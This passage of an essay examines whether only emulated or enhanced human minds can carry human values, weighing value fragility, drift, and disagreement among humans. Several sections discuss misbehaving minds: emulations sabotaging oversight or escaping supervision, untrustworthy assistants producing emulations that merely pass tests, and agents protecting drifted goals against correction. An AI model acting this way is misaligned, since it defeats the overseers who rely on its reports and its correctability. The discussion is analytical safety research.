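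According to Eth, Bostrom concluded that it might be better to promote designed AI, even if emulation is safer, to avoid brain-like AI. Eth prefers to look for technologies that help emulation more than they help brain-like AI. He argues that emulation needs more detail about the brain, while brain-like AI needs more understanding of how the brain works, so he favours tiny probes that could record fine detail inside a living brain. But the probes would presumably improve understanding too. Neuroscience seems to have contributed little to recent progress in AI, so the danger of brain-like AI may be smaller than Bostrom feared, or just further off.

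### The claim that alignment requires emulation

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay, makes a much stronger claim for emulation. It first argues that a fast emulation of a person would be more capable than she is and would, in favourable cases, want very nearly what she wants. The essay calls this an existence proof that such minds are possible. It then proposes that emulation is essentially the only way to create one.

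The essay divides this into a weaker and a stronger claim. "Weak upload necessity" is the claim that building an agent that is smarter than a typical person and aligned to her is very difficult in practice unless the agent is built, openly or not, around an emulation of her. "Strong upload necessity" is the claim that no successor can be perfectly aligned unless it is an emulation. The essay calls the stronger claim reasonably plausible.

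The main illustration is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what its user wants from her behavior. The machine would not need to know how she bends her wrist when she flosses. But to predict what she would want across a vast range of new tasks, it might need an increasingly detailed model of her, until it was running a full emulation. The claim is that if the method succeeds, it probably does so because the machine ends up emulating the user.

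The obvious counterexamples are people who look after one another's interests without being copies of one another. The essay grants that a completely selfless altruist might be one, but argues that parents are not truly aligned to their children, since they shape their children's values to suit their own. It also argues that close friends are aligned only because each has a detailed mental model of the other. These replies make the claim hard to test, because any case of one person serving another well can count as either imperfect alignment or partial emulation. The essay also supports the claim by pointing out that nobody has produced a convincing alternative plan, which is weak evidence that none exists.

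The claim is also narrower than the fragility thesis. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* rejects the idea of "human values" altogether and considers only whether a machine can share the values of one person. Some of those values refer to the person who holds them. A mathematician who wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving problems herself would not be satisfied if a machine solved them for her. But a future that disappointed her in this way could still be full of people making discoveries and enjoying them. So even if upload necessity is true, a designed mind might bring about a future that most people would consider very good.

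The essay proposes making an emulation by training a program instead of scanning a brain. Engineers would train the program from scratch to imitate one person's actions, giving it recordings of her brain activity to make this easier. As training went on, they would give it older and older recordings, so that it had to predict her choices and could not just read them off. The essay takes seriously Yudkowsky's warning that an alien actress who could predict everything you do would have to be smarter than you, and might have goals of her own. So a program could imitate a person perfectly in training without wanting what she wants. But if the method worked, and if learned copies count as emulations, the claim that only emulations can be trusted would not rule out training.

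### Enhanced humans as an alternative

Yudkowsky now also favours a route through human minds, though he means enhanced people at least as much as emulations. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk, reports that he regards amplification as a main way, or the main way, to avoid extinction by AI, assuming that people can delay superhuman AI for a while. The hope is that much smarter people would work out how to align it. The essay also gives a quick argument for amplification. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and their present intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best level, so making them more intelligent would probably reduce it. This argument is about ability, and it works only if the enhanced people still want roughly what they wanted before.

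Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, describes enhancement as "one of the most hopeful strategies available" compared with entrusting the future to opaque machines. It argues that some very intelligent people are also very altruistic, and that others have a chance of telling which ones are really kind. Enhancing researchers to "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be enough for them to notice their blind spots and get alignment right on the first attempt.

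If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that the enhanced researchers would only need to be intelligent enough to work out how to build superintelligent machines that were "truly aligned and stable". They would not have to become superintelligent themselves, and so would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. The page contrasts building such machines with growing them, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares describe present-day training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some trouble from incentives and coordination among the researchers, but think it manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic and become more intelligent only slowly.

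Under this plan, a designed mind eventually holds most of the power, so Yudkowsky and Soares cannot believe that only human-derived minds could ever carry human values. They doubt that people with today's abilities can give those values to a machine, particularly with current methods.

### The missing premise

The fragility thesis does not imply that only human-derived minds can carry human values, since another kind of mind might learn them, as Yudkowsky recommended in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. He remarks in *Value is Fragile* that the criterion for improving on human morals exists only in human brains, but a mind that did not start as a human brain could still learn that criterion from people.

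To get from his thesis to the claim about human-derived minds, the argument has to run something like this:

- The future will have almost no worth unless the most powerful minds inherit human values reliably and in detail.
- An accurate copy of a suitable human brain inherits them in this way, and so does a carefully enhanced human.
- No other way of making a mind reliably passes them on.
- So people can rely only on human-derived minds to carry human values.

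The one premise Yudkowsky's thesis does not supply is that no other way is reliable. This could mean that no other way will ever work. That claim would justify never giving great power to a designed mind, but the only argument for anything like it is the one for strong upload necessity, which concerns perfect alignment to one person. The premise could also mean that the other ways are very difficult, so people should try copying or enhancement first and attempt a designed mind later, with better researchers. Salamon's plan and the plan of Yudkowsky and Soares both fit this second reading.

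The most defensible version of the claim that only human-derived minds reliably carry human values is that present training methods cannot reliably instill those values in machines. This version makes no claim about all possible minds, and researchers can test it on existing systems. It could also stop being true as methods improve. If engineers learned to check a machine's final goals, the case for preferring copied minds would be much weaker. The premise about copies needs a defence too, because an emulation that starts with a person's values may not keep them after running for a while.

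## The reply that emulations drift too

An accurate copy of a brain has its original's values on the day it starts running, but the long-run future depends on what the most powerful minds want centuries later. By then a copied mind may have moved to a new kind of body, been edited many times, thought for a long time, and created successors, and it could have lost some of its values in any of these ways. This is usually called value drift, a change in an agent's values over time that its earlier self would not endorse on reflection. Bostrom's warning about corrupted values covers both drift and copying errors.

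Drift is a bigger problem for people who prefer emulations because they think human values are fragile. Someone who thinks roughly right values are good enough can accept a little drift. But if losing one crucial value would ruin the future, an emulation that loses it after three hundred years is almost as bad as a mind designed without it.

### How a copied mind could lose its values

Some of the loss might happen before the emulation has done anything. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) imagines that the first useful emulations might loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had gradually altered to improve their performance. A business that waited for more trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous advantage to one that didn't. This scenario weakens his own suggestion that an emulation which works at all will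 have roughly the right motives. Modelling errors could also cause harm slowly. If the program got the brain's learning rules slightly wrong, the emulation might become a different person over twenty years, even if it had passed every test in its first week.

Even a perfect copy of a person would live in a very different world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) write in *AGI and Lock-in* that people's values can change in response to starvation, aging, social pressure to conform, and new facts or arguments. They think humans probably change in these ways because it helped their ancestors reproduce. An emulation need not starve or grow old, but it would face social pressures that no human has faced. It might spend its days among copies of itself. If it ran a thousand times faster than a person, it would wait over an hour of its own time for someone to finish a five-second remark. *Alignment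 as uploading with more steps*, which is favorable to emulation, accepts that a copy made once would tend to drift away from its original without countermeasures. The copy would have to keep studying the original to keep up with her goals.

The length of an emulation's life is another problem. Salamon hoped that fast emulations could spend four thousand years of their own time making AI safe. Nobody has seen what happens to a human mind after even two hundred years. Her plan works only if human values last for some fifty lifetimes or the emulations can pass the work on to fresh copies.

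Copies can also come into conflict without drifting, because many human goals refer to the person who has them. Two copies of a man who wants to be happy will each want their own happiness, and they may fight over it.

Deliberate editing is probably the most dangerous route. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part causes trouble in others, and warned that once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast". Evolution tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts as they are now. An engineer who enlarges one region strengthens its signals relative to the rest, and by the fifth such change is working on a brain unlike any that evolution tested.

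Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how emulations might be edited. Experimenters would alter the software of many copies to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of the altered copies would probably end up impaired or mentally ill, but a few might become more productive, and the experimenters would keep those and delete the others. Because they would be selecting for productivity, a copy that had become quicker but colder would survive. Competition would push them to accept such changes, since easy copying could once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values, as Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First*.

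Some people conclude that nobody can raise an emulation's intelligence much without changing its preferences. Engineers can copy a brain without knowing what the person's values are or how the brain stores them, but they need that knowledge to hold the values constant while improving the brain. They could put the problem off for a long time, though, because an emulation that merely runs faster, or works alongside a thousand copies of itself, can achieve much more than its original without anyone editing it.

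An emulation might reason its way to new values even if nobody edits it. Bostrom suggests that some people might want to change their final goals to make them more consistent. Suppose a woman cares about both honesty and kindness and has never worked out which should take priority when they conflict. Given a thousand years to resolve this, she might reason her way to a neat principle that leaves almost no room for one of them, and that principle could still be a mistake.

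The last route to drift is building successors. Chalmers observed that even if every system tries to pass its values on to the next, the next system's makers may not foresee every consequence of how they create or enhance it. Salamon said that whole brain emulation is "not a stable state", because emulated researchers could design more powerful AI faster than human researchers could. They would then have to give human values to a designed mind, which is the problem that copying a brain was meant to avoid. Even if they succeeded, as she hoped, the role of carrying human values would pass from human-derived minds to designed ones.

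### How small losses add up

Suppose engineers edit an emulation many times and each edit preserves 99% of what matters. After n edits the surviving share is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten edits and about 37% after a hundred. More careful editing that preserves 99.9% each time slows the loss but doesn't stop it, leaving about 90% after a hundred edits and about 37% after a thousand.

Someone who accepts the fragility thesis might instead read the 99% as the chance that an edit leaves every crucial value intact. After a hundred edits, there would then be a 37% chance that all the crucial values had survived and a 63% chance that at least one had been lost. The imagined designers who had to install twenty crucial values separately faced almost exactly the same odds. The emulation starts with all its crucial values intact, but each edit adds a little to the total risk of losing one.

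These invented numbers assume that the losses are independent, that each edit removes the same fraction of what is left, and that nobody repairs anything. If either of the first two assumptions is wrong, later losses could be larger or smaller. An edit that made an emulation less cautious would make its next edits riskier, while one that helped it understand its own mind would make them safer. If the first edit lost 1% and each later one lost half as much as the one before, the total loss would stay below 2%, however many edits followed.

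In the long run, a fairly clumsy repair process does more good than a tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the edits. Suppose each edit preserves 99% of what is left, and after every edit somebody finds and restores a tenth of everything lost so far. The surviving share then levels off at about 92%. If they restore half, it levels off at about 99%.

An emulation left to itself may see nothing wrong with how its values have drifted. It judges them by its current standards, and if those have shifted too, it has no reason to change its values back. It may even protect its new values, for the reason Bostrom gave for expecting agents to protect their goals. Each change then starts from where the last one ended. Unless some part of the emulation or its society still holds the old standards, nothing will correct the drift.

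### Saved copies and other safeguards

An emulation is software, so its makers can preserve its original values in a saved copy. Salamon mentioned the simplest safeguard, restarting from that copy if the emulation later seems different. Shulman extended this idea to a whole organisation. The makers would test copies of one emulation with psychological examinations and staged situations, and monitor the software directly, until they had a clear picture of its loyalties. They would then fill the organisation with copies from the same saved state, and replace each one with a fresh copy after a short period of work, before its values had time to change.

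Each worker would have to accept deletion. Shulman thinks suitable people might, either because they would regard the next copy as themselves or because they cared more about the shared project than their own survival. He cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she would die.

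The obvious drawback of restarting is that the fresh copy has learned nothing since its makers saved it. Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objected that an organisation which relied on brief copies of one emulation could innovate much less. Copies adapt to the work they do, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. He also thought detecting and removing differences in values might be quite expensive. Restarting would probably suit a guard or an inspector better than a scientist who needs ten years to understand a problem. The scientist's employers could save a new copy of her after the ten years, but that copy would include any changes in her values during that time.

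Comparing copies can catch some of these changes. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that before an important decision, an institution could start several copies of the original mind, give each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and let them discuss the answer. If their verdicts depended on the order, something irrelevant would be influencing them. The institution could also take a majority vote. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of having gone wrong, the chance that at least two had gone wrong would be only about 0.03%. But voting removes only random differences. Three copies that had lived for a century in the same strange society could easily have drifted the same way, and their agreement would then be very weak evidence that they hadn't gone wrong.

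Digital error correction protects only against accidental corruption of data. A computer can store many copies of the same information and use the version that most of them share. It can also run each step of a calculation on several machines and pass on the most common result. The chance of an error falls exponentially as hardware is added, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a mind's stored values could last for millions or even billions of years without an accidental change. But none of the routes described above depends on faulty hardware. An emulation could read a persuasive book and come to despise weak people even if every calculation were correct.

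Shulman proposed in 2012 that people put the poor, untrustworthy early emulations to work, under supervision, on the research needed to make trustworthy ones. This would shorten the period in which businesses would be tempted to use bad ones. Human supervisors would have to check the work for sabotage and prevent escapes, so it would go more slowly than if they could trust the workers, but Shulman still expects a large gain in speed. The supervisors would also need a way to recognise a trustworthy emulation, and an untrustworthy assistant might be good at producing emulations that merely passed the tests.

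Several of these methods would be terrible to use on a person. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and an emulation that thinks and acts like a particular woman may well have the same moral claims she does. Salamon expected that moral objections might prevent such schemes. The same methods could keep a tyrant's police loyal forever. Shulman lists "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism" among the things that teams of identical, regularly restarted copies could bring about.

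### Whether designed minds would hold their goals better

Almost all of these safeguards are also available for designed minds, since they are software too. Engineers can save them, restart them, run several at once and protect their data from errors. Resetting them might also raise fewer ethical problems, since it may be possible to design a mind for which a reset is harmless. If safeguards determine whether values last or decay, they give emulations little advantage.

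Designed minds may even drift less than emulations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that emulations would transfer human goals "in great detail", but that people drift in many unnecessary ways and that new designs should eventually allow more control. A designed mind could lack the desires for survival, status and sex that compete with a person's other aims. Its makers might also design it so that they could read its thoughts and notice drift early. In the best case, it would store its goals separately from its beliefs, so that learning new facts wouldn't change its goals.

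Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If a designed mind's values were like that, new experiences might shift them as well. Today's language models are closer to this than to a program with its goals in a separate file. Even such a program would have to define its goals in terms of other concepts. If its goal is to protect people and it later revises its idea of what a person is, it may start protecting something else. Bostrom adds that an agent has a reason to discard part of its goals when storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. This could be a problem for a mind with a thousand human values, some of which hardly ever affect a decision.

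Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also give a reason people might hand control to a designed mind whose values were only similar to theirs. If that mind never had to make another imperfect handover, the result might be better than if many generations of humans each passed on their values imperfectly. In terms of the earlier illustration, a single loss of 10% leaves 90%, while a hundred losses of 1% leave 37%. The argument works well if the value of the future falls in proportion to how much of human values is lost. It would not persuade someone who thinks the missing 10% might include boredom or sympathy.

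Whatever protects a mind's values from change also protects any mistakes in them. If a designed mind starts out with no concern for novelty, perfect error correction will keep it that way. A saved copy of an emulation is valuable because it holds a person's actual values, including ones nobody has identified, while a saved copy of a designed mind is only as good as its designers' work.

So people might do best to combine the two. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that preserves its goals as one or more stored minds, which could be emulations, and starts them afresh to judge difficult cases. The systems that do the work need not fully share those goals, as long as they aim to do what the judges would want and ask when they are unsure. Human-derived minds would then carry the values, while designed minds did nearly everything else. Designed minds would still need the right motives,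 but giving them those motives might be easier, since faithfulness to a judge is simpler to test for than the whole of human morality.

### When a change is an improvement

An emulation also inherits its original's metamorals, so some of the changes in its values will be improvements. The emulation of a judge who believed in harsh sentences might spend fifty subjective years reading about the lives of prisoners, decide that she has been treating similar people very differently, and come to favour mercy. Alternatively, an engineer might edit her to improve her concentration, and afterwards the suffering of prisoners might no longer move her. Both are changes in her values, but the original judge would probably accept the first if someone explained the reasons to her, while the second would appal her.

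The first change may not have altered her final values. Bostrom distinguishes a change in what someone values from a change in her beliefs about what she values, and the judge may have found out how much she had always cared about fairness. It is often hard to tell which has happened. A designed mind with perfectly stable goals might never make either kind of discovery. If its makers had given it the judge's opinions on sentencing but not her sense of fairness, it would keep handing out harsh sentences.

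The later mind's approval is poor evidence that a change was growth, since a mind that had drifted badly would approve of itself too. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* doubted the claim that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter guessed that about 70% of this endorsement is a tautology, because people judge by the values they now have, that another 20% is rationalisation after the fact, and that the past self would really have agreed in only the remaining 10%. The percentages are rough, but the past self's agreement does seem to be what matters.

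One could check an emulation for value drift by asking an earlier version of it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving the earlier, less informed version an accurate summary of what the later one wants. If the earlier version is confident that the later one has broken a rule it never wanted broken, that is a sign of drift. Humans cannot consult their past selves this way, so emulations might be able to monitor their values better than any human has.

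However, the earlier version could be wrong. It might reject a good change out of a prejudice that the later version had outgrown, or accept a bad change because a much cleverer version of itself had written the summary. An institution that always sided with the earlier version would make no moral progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even incoherent values could remain stable if the institution that held them prevented progress in philosophy. Chalmers notes that if Kant was right about reason and morality, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values because they were irrational, and its predecessors might be unable to see why.

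All of this depends on the metamorals surviving, because once an edit has damaged them, every later change can look like growth to the emulation. An emulation that has only lived and thought is therefore much easier to trust than one that engineers have repeatedly altered. That is a good reason to leave the first emulations unedited for as long as possible, and to run them faster or give them more colleagues when they need to get more done.

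## The reply that the argument counts against other humans as well

A perfect emulation of a woman's brain, with values that never changed, would still carry only one person's values. Everyone else would have to hope that those values were close enough to their own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), where "atheism" means refusing to trust other minds to be good by default. Any two people differ at least slightly in what they value. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures once a powerful agent pursues them hard enough, one human's ideal future may be worthless to another.

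### People who would fail the test

Some people hold much the same values as the incomplete minds in *Value is Fragile*. Carlsmith writes that various friends of his would accept a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or life inside an experience machine, though he admits he moves in "strange circles". If they still thought so on reflection, by Yudkowsky's standards they would be little better than paperclip maximisers. Carlsmith doesn't favour experience machines himself, but he would strongly prefer a universe of them to one of paperclips.

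He also compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and even belong to the same blogging communities. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would empty it. Classical utilitarians might also split over exactly which experience is the most pleasant, and each faction would then think the others were wasting the universe.

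The conflict between egoists doesn't depend on any subtle difference in their values. Bob wants pleasure and status for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally, so even a perfect copy of Bob would not pursue what Sally wants. Most people are not complete egoists, but many care much more about their own family or community than about strangers.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on why such differences usually stay hidden. People developed their moral theories to fit the same everyday cases, so nearly all the theories imply that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Alexander compares them to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might imply that we should cover the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might imply that we should sing hymns forever inside giant cubes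 of semiprecious stone. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, in which one person's values are the proxy for another's.

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, applies the point to emulations. Stalin had human desires but did not serve those of other Russians. Wanting what is best for someone else is unusual enough to have its own word, love, and even loving parents are not completely selfless. Dearnaley concludes that the claim about human-derived minds is backwards, because people would need well-aligned AI to keep powerful emulations in order. His worry does not depend on value fragility, because a selfish dictator could make life miserable for everyone else even if most small differences in values were harmless.

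### The regress to the present self

If every small difference in values is fatal, a person should trust only a mind with exactly their own values, and no other human has one. They couldn't trust their future self either, because reading a book, falling in love or feeling ill might permanently change their values. The only safe dictator would be their present self, who would stop being safe as soon as those values changed at all.

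Carlsmith offers this conclusion as a warning. He doesn't believe it, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. But he argues that the assumptions behind the fear of designed minds lead towards this conclusion unless there is some further reason why it doesn't follow, and that people who hold those assumptions should give that reason.

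In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter distrusts even his present self with unlimited power, partly because power corrupts. He also doesn't know how to reflect well except among people about as powerful as he is. If he is right, the regress has no safe end, even at the present self, and a person's values on reflection may depend on having equals to argue with.

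### Two claims that have to be true together

Ordinary human differences are fatal only if two separate claims are both true. Carlsmith distinguishes them roughly as follows:

- **Value fragility:** if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future that one of them optimises very hard will be worth little to the other.
- **Non-convergent reflection:** if two agents start with slightly different desires and convictions, they will still have somewhat different values after reflecting.

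Suppose a man likes experience machines and a woman hates them. She has reason to fear his emulation as she would fear a paperclip maximiser only if values are fragile and people don't converge. If people do converge, the two would come to agree once they had both thought long enough, and either could safely run the universe on their shared conclusions, even if values are fragile. If people don't converge but values are not fragile, the two would go on disagreeing, but each would find the other's ideal future pretty good.

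Carlsmith guesses that non-convergent reflection is false in its extreme form, since small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised to find other people's ideal futures great by his own standards. If reflection does make the values of similar minds converge, it would correct some copying errors and drift in emulations. It would also correct small errors in a designed mind, provided the mind reflected in a similar way.

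### Whether people would converge

People share most of their genes, the basic structure of their brains and much of their upbringing. A defender of the fragility thesis can argue that these similarities will lead them to agree on reflection, even if they disagree now. Yudkowsky seems to rely on something like this. In a passage quoted in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, he considers a psychopath who, if fully informed, would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. This man still shares a moral frame of reference with everyone else, because he has the metamorals to recognise what is wrong with him. Yudkowsky warns against treating other humans as mere "different optimization processes", a description he reserves for things like paperclip maximisers.

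One commenter in the same discussion reads Yudkowsky as claiming only that humans' goals would end up in a small region of the space of all possible goals. That is much weaker than claiming that humans would agree with one another. A psychopath's ideal future would probably not consist of paperclips, but it might still exclude the rest of us.

Carlsmith calls human convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He points out that the usual reasons for expecting an AI's reflection to go wrong apply to people too. Soares expects the first powerful AI systems to have conflicting drives, and their eventual goals to depend on the details of how they resolve those conflicts. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its strange values. Humans also have conflicting drives, and reality doesn't correct their values either.

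*Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives an example of how similar people might come to disagree without either clearly making a mistake. Two people believe that coercion is wrong, and both come to think of their own minds as made up of competing parts. One decides that only coercing other people matters, and keeps forcing himself to do his duty. The other decides that bullying herself with guilt is coercion too, and lets her moral side dominate her less.

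In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill say they don't think people's present agreement is good evidence of future agreement. People with different final values all want health and wealth now, because these are useful for almost anything, but they may want very different things once they have plenty of both. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles.

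The comparison with walking assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a walker who has taken 10,000 steps is typically about 100 steps away. But if shared human nature drew each walker a tenth of the way back to a common centre before every step, the typical distance from it would level off at about 2.3 steps. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how strong the pull is, which nobody has measured.

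Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is far too weak. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching that agreement without a moral truth as a guide to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. If there is a moral truth strong enough to draw people together, it might draw AI systems and aliens too. They therefore think it more likely that there is either almost no convergence or a broad convergence that includes some machines than that humans would converge with one another while AI systems would not.

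This is a serious problem for the claim that only human-derived minds are reliable, since that claim fits best with the middle possibility. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could have, which is a high standard. A defender of emulation only needs a stranger's future to be much better than nothing. A future with a fifth of its possible value would fail their test, but most people would still greatly prefer it to paperclips.

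### Compromise without agreement

People whose values never converge can still bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People can also share resources. For example, those who value only bliss and those who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

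Some people with similar values would find it harder to strike a deal than people with very different values. Two believers who each want the universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, but either might do well by trading with an environmentalist. Threats could also undo the gains from trade. If Alice knows that Bob hates animal cruelty, she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals.

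Bargaining works only if people with different values have some power, which is a reason to emulate many people rather than trust one. In an exchange in *A world of competing human emulations*, a commenter objected that a perfect copy of the wrong person would be as dangerous as a rogue AI, and mentioned preachers who seemed suspiciously pleased that Hell existed. The reply was that more than ten people, and perhaps eventually everyone, should have emulations, and that the decent ones would band together to enforce norms, as people do now.

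Carlsmith similarly notes that people have never had identical values, and that they live together partly by making sure nobody can become dictator. He thinks this makes the danger from AI look less like a problem of values and more like one of power. But he warns that a balance of power between machines that want paperclips, staples and thumbtacks would do little for humans, who might be too weak to bargain with any of them.

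### Hanson's objection

The argument also counts against humans who do not exist yet. Hanson argues in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023) that our descendants would soon have values unlike ours even if nobody built AI. Anthropologists have found that human culture is very flexible. Over the past 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and he expects that rate to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Most people who answered his questions worried far more about AI having the wrong values than about humans having them, but he says they could not really explain why.

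In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases two debates that Hanson held on this subject. Grace suggested that instrumental values change a great deal while a core, such as the wish to experience happiness, stays much the same. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. This view implies that most of the value would survive four thousand years of cultural difference.

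In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith suggests judging such changes by whether the earlier people would accept them on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have persuaded him that it was wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Hanson doubts that reasoning had much to do with such changes. Carlsmith replies that if our descendants' values would horrify us even on reflection, we have a reason to try to influence those values, and no reason to stop worrying about AI. He is uneasy about such control, but he does not think Hanson has shown that it would be wrong.

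### The dilemma and the ways out

Anyone who prefers emulations because values are fragile therefore has to decide whether the differences between humans are tolerable. If they are, some errors in a designed mind may be tolerable too. If they are not, emulating somebody else does not safeguard one's own values.

The defender can answer that humans differ from one another less than a designed mind would differ from them. Let h be the largest difference in values between ordinary people, e the error that remains in a designed mind, and t the largest difference that still leaves a future worth having. Emulations are safe and designed minds are not if h ≤ t < e. This position is consistent, but the defender who takes it must give up the claim that any slight error is fatal. Designers could then aim for a mind that differs from us no more than our neighbours do, and whether they can build one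 is an engineering question.

People's stated moral theories may also exaggerate how much their values differ. A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* suggests that people use such theories mainly to justify what their instincts already favour. A negative utilitarian who had the power to empty the universe of life might be appalled by the idea and revise the theory. This is plausible for many people, but relying on it would be risky.

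Another answer is that differences between humans are safer, because most people care to some extent about what others want. Another commenter in that discussion argues that this concern matters more than having similar tastes. If part of what I want is for you to get what you want, then pursuing my values harder need not ruin the future for you. If the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagines had kept this concern, it would presumably let existing people go on seeking novelty, although it might still fill the rest of the universe with new minds that never got bored.

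This is probably the defender's best answer, but it makes the choice of whom to emulate very important. An emulation of a man who cared little about others would lack the concern for others that made human differences safe. A designed mind that had this concern might be better to live alongside, even if its own tastes were strange.

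## The reply that a roughly right set of values is enough

Suppose a designed mind cares about nearly everything people care about, but gives too little weight to privacy and has a slightly odd idea of friendship. If values are fragile, a future run by this mind might be worth almost nothing. Some writers think it would probably be rather good. They believe an agent can miss human values by some margin and still obtain most of the value. Anyone who would trust an emulation of a stranger already accepts some margin. The dispute is over how wide that margin is and how good a future has to be to count as a success.

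### Missing parts and distorted parts

Katja Grace made this reply in 2019. She objected that the usual examples delete a whole component of value, such as consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils, a kind of mistake people make when they write a description by hand. A program that has learned from thousands of photographs also grasps faces imperfectly, but most of what it produces will look very much like a face to us. Grace guessed that values acquired through machine learning would be wrong in this milder way and would destroy much less.

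*Value is Fragile* offers little against this guess, because all its examples are of value systems with parts missing. Yudkowsky's aliens with a distorted sense of boredom come closer to a counterexample, but the distortion is large.

A commenter on Grace's essay proposed searching for the image that a cat-recognition program rates as most cat-like, then checking whether a person would call it a cat. Researchers who have tried this sort of search have mostly got noise and strange repeating patterns. A program can therefore be good at recognising ordinary examples even though the image it rates highest is nonsense, which is a small-scale case of extremal Goodhart. Image generators produce convincing faces partly because their makers train them to produce typical pictures, not to find the one with the highest score. Grace's comparison is reassuring only if a powerful mind would use its values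 more as an image generator does than to search for the outcome they rate highest.

The word "slightly" is also a problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Grace that nobody has defined the distance between two sets of values. Two sets that a person considers close may be far apart in a machine's internal representation, or vice versa. An error that is tiny by the machine's measure could then remove something people care about deeply. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at picking up which things people consider similar. Wentworth doubted that anyone could check whether it had done so for values. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, whereas Wentworth thought a prediction that nobody could verify was useless for safety. Grace's reply is the same kind of prediction as Shah's, so it could be correct and still be a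 poor basis for giving AI control of the world.

### Fragile to which errors

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed this debate and concluded that people were arguing about different propositions. He treats fragility as a measure of how much worse an outcome becomes, by human standards, when a powerful agent's motives are changed. That depends on which changes one considers and on what happens afterwards, so "value is fragile" is neither true nor false until someone specifies both.

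Two people could agree exactly about what an AI system has got wrong and still disagree about whether value is fragile. Someone who expects the system to seize power and maximise without limit will say it is, while someone who expects many fairly well-behaved systems that people keep adjusting will say it isn't. Turner gives the example of the programs that choose what people see on social media. In a society that already managed such programs well, people would have lost less of their attention and control to the same flaws.

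In the discussion below the review, Wentworth sketched a toy model of which errors matter. Call the value of the best possible world 1, and let dᵢ be how far the actual world differs from it in some respect i. Near the best world, the loss is roughly

L ≈ ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where λᵢ is how sharply people's satisfaction falls off in that respect. An error of 0.5 where λ is 0.1 costs about 0.01. The same error where λ is 8 costs 1, which is everything. So value can be tolerant of most errors and fragile to a few of the same size. Wentworth said the model had a long list of problems. One is that the approximation holds only near the best world, and an agent that searches hard for something else may end up far away from it.

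Turner does not reject Yudkowsky's thesis. A decent world uses resources that would serve most other goals better if used differently, so something connected to human values has to decide how they are used. But humanity itself could do that, with AI as a tool. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher interested in neuroscience, had pointed out that a machine that respected people's wish to stay in control would presumably ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. Such a machine would have to get that one value right, but it could be wrong about many others because people could correct it later.

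### Values that are easy to satisfy

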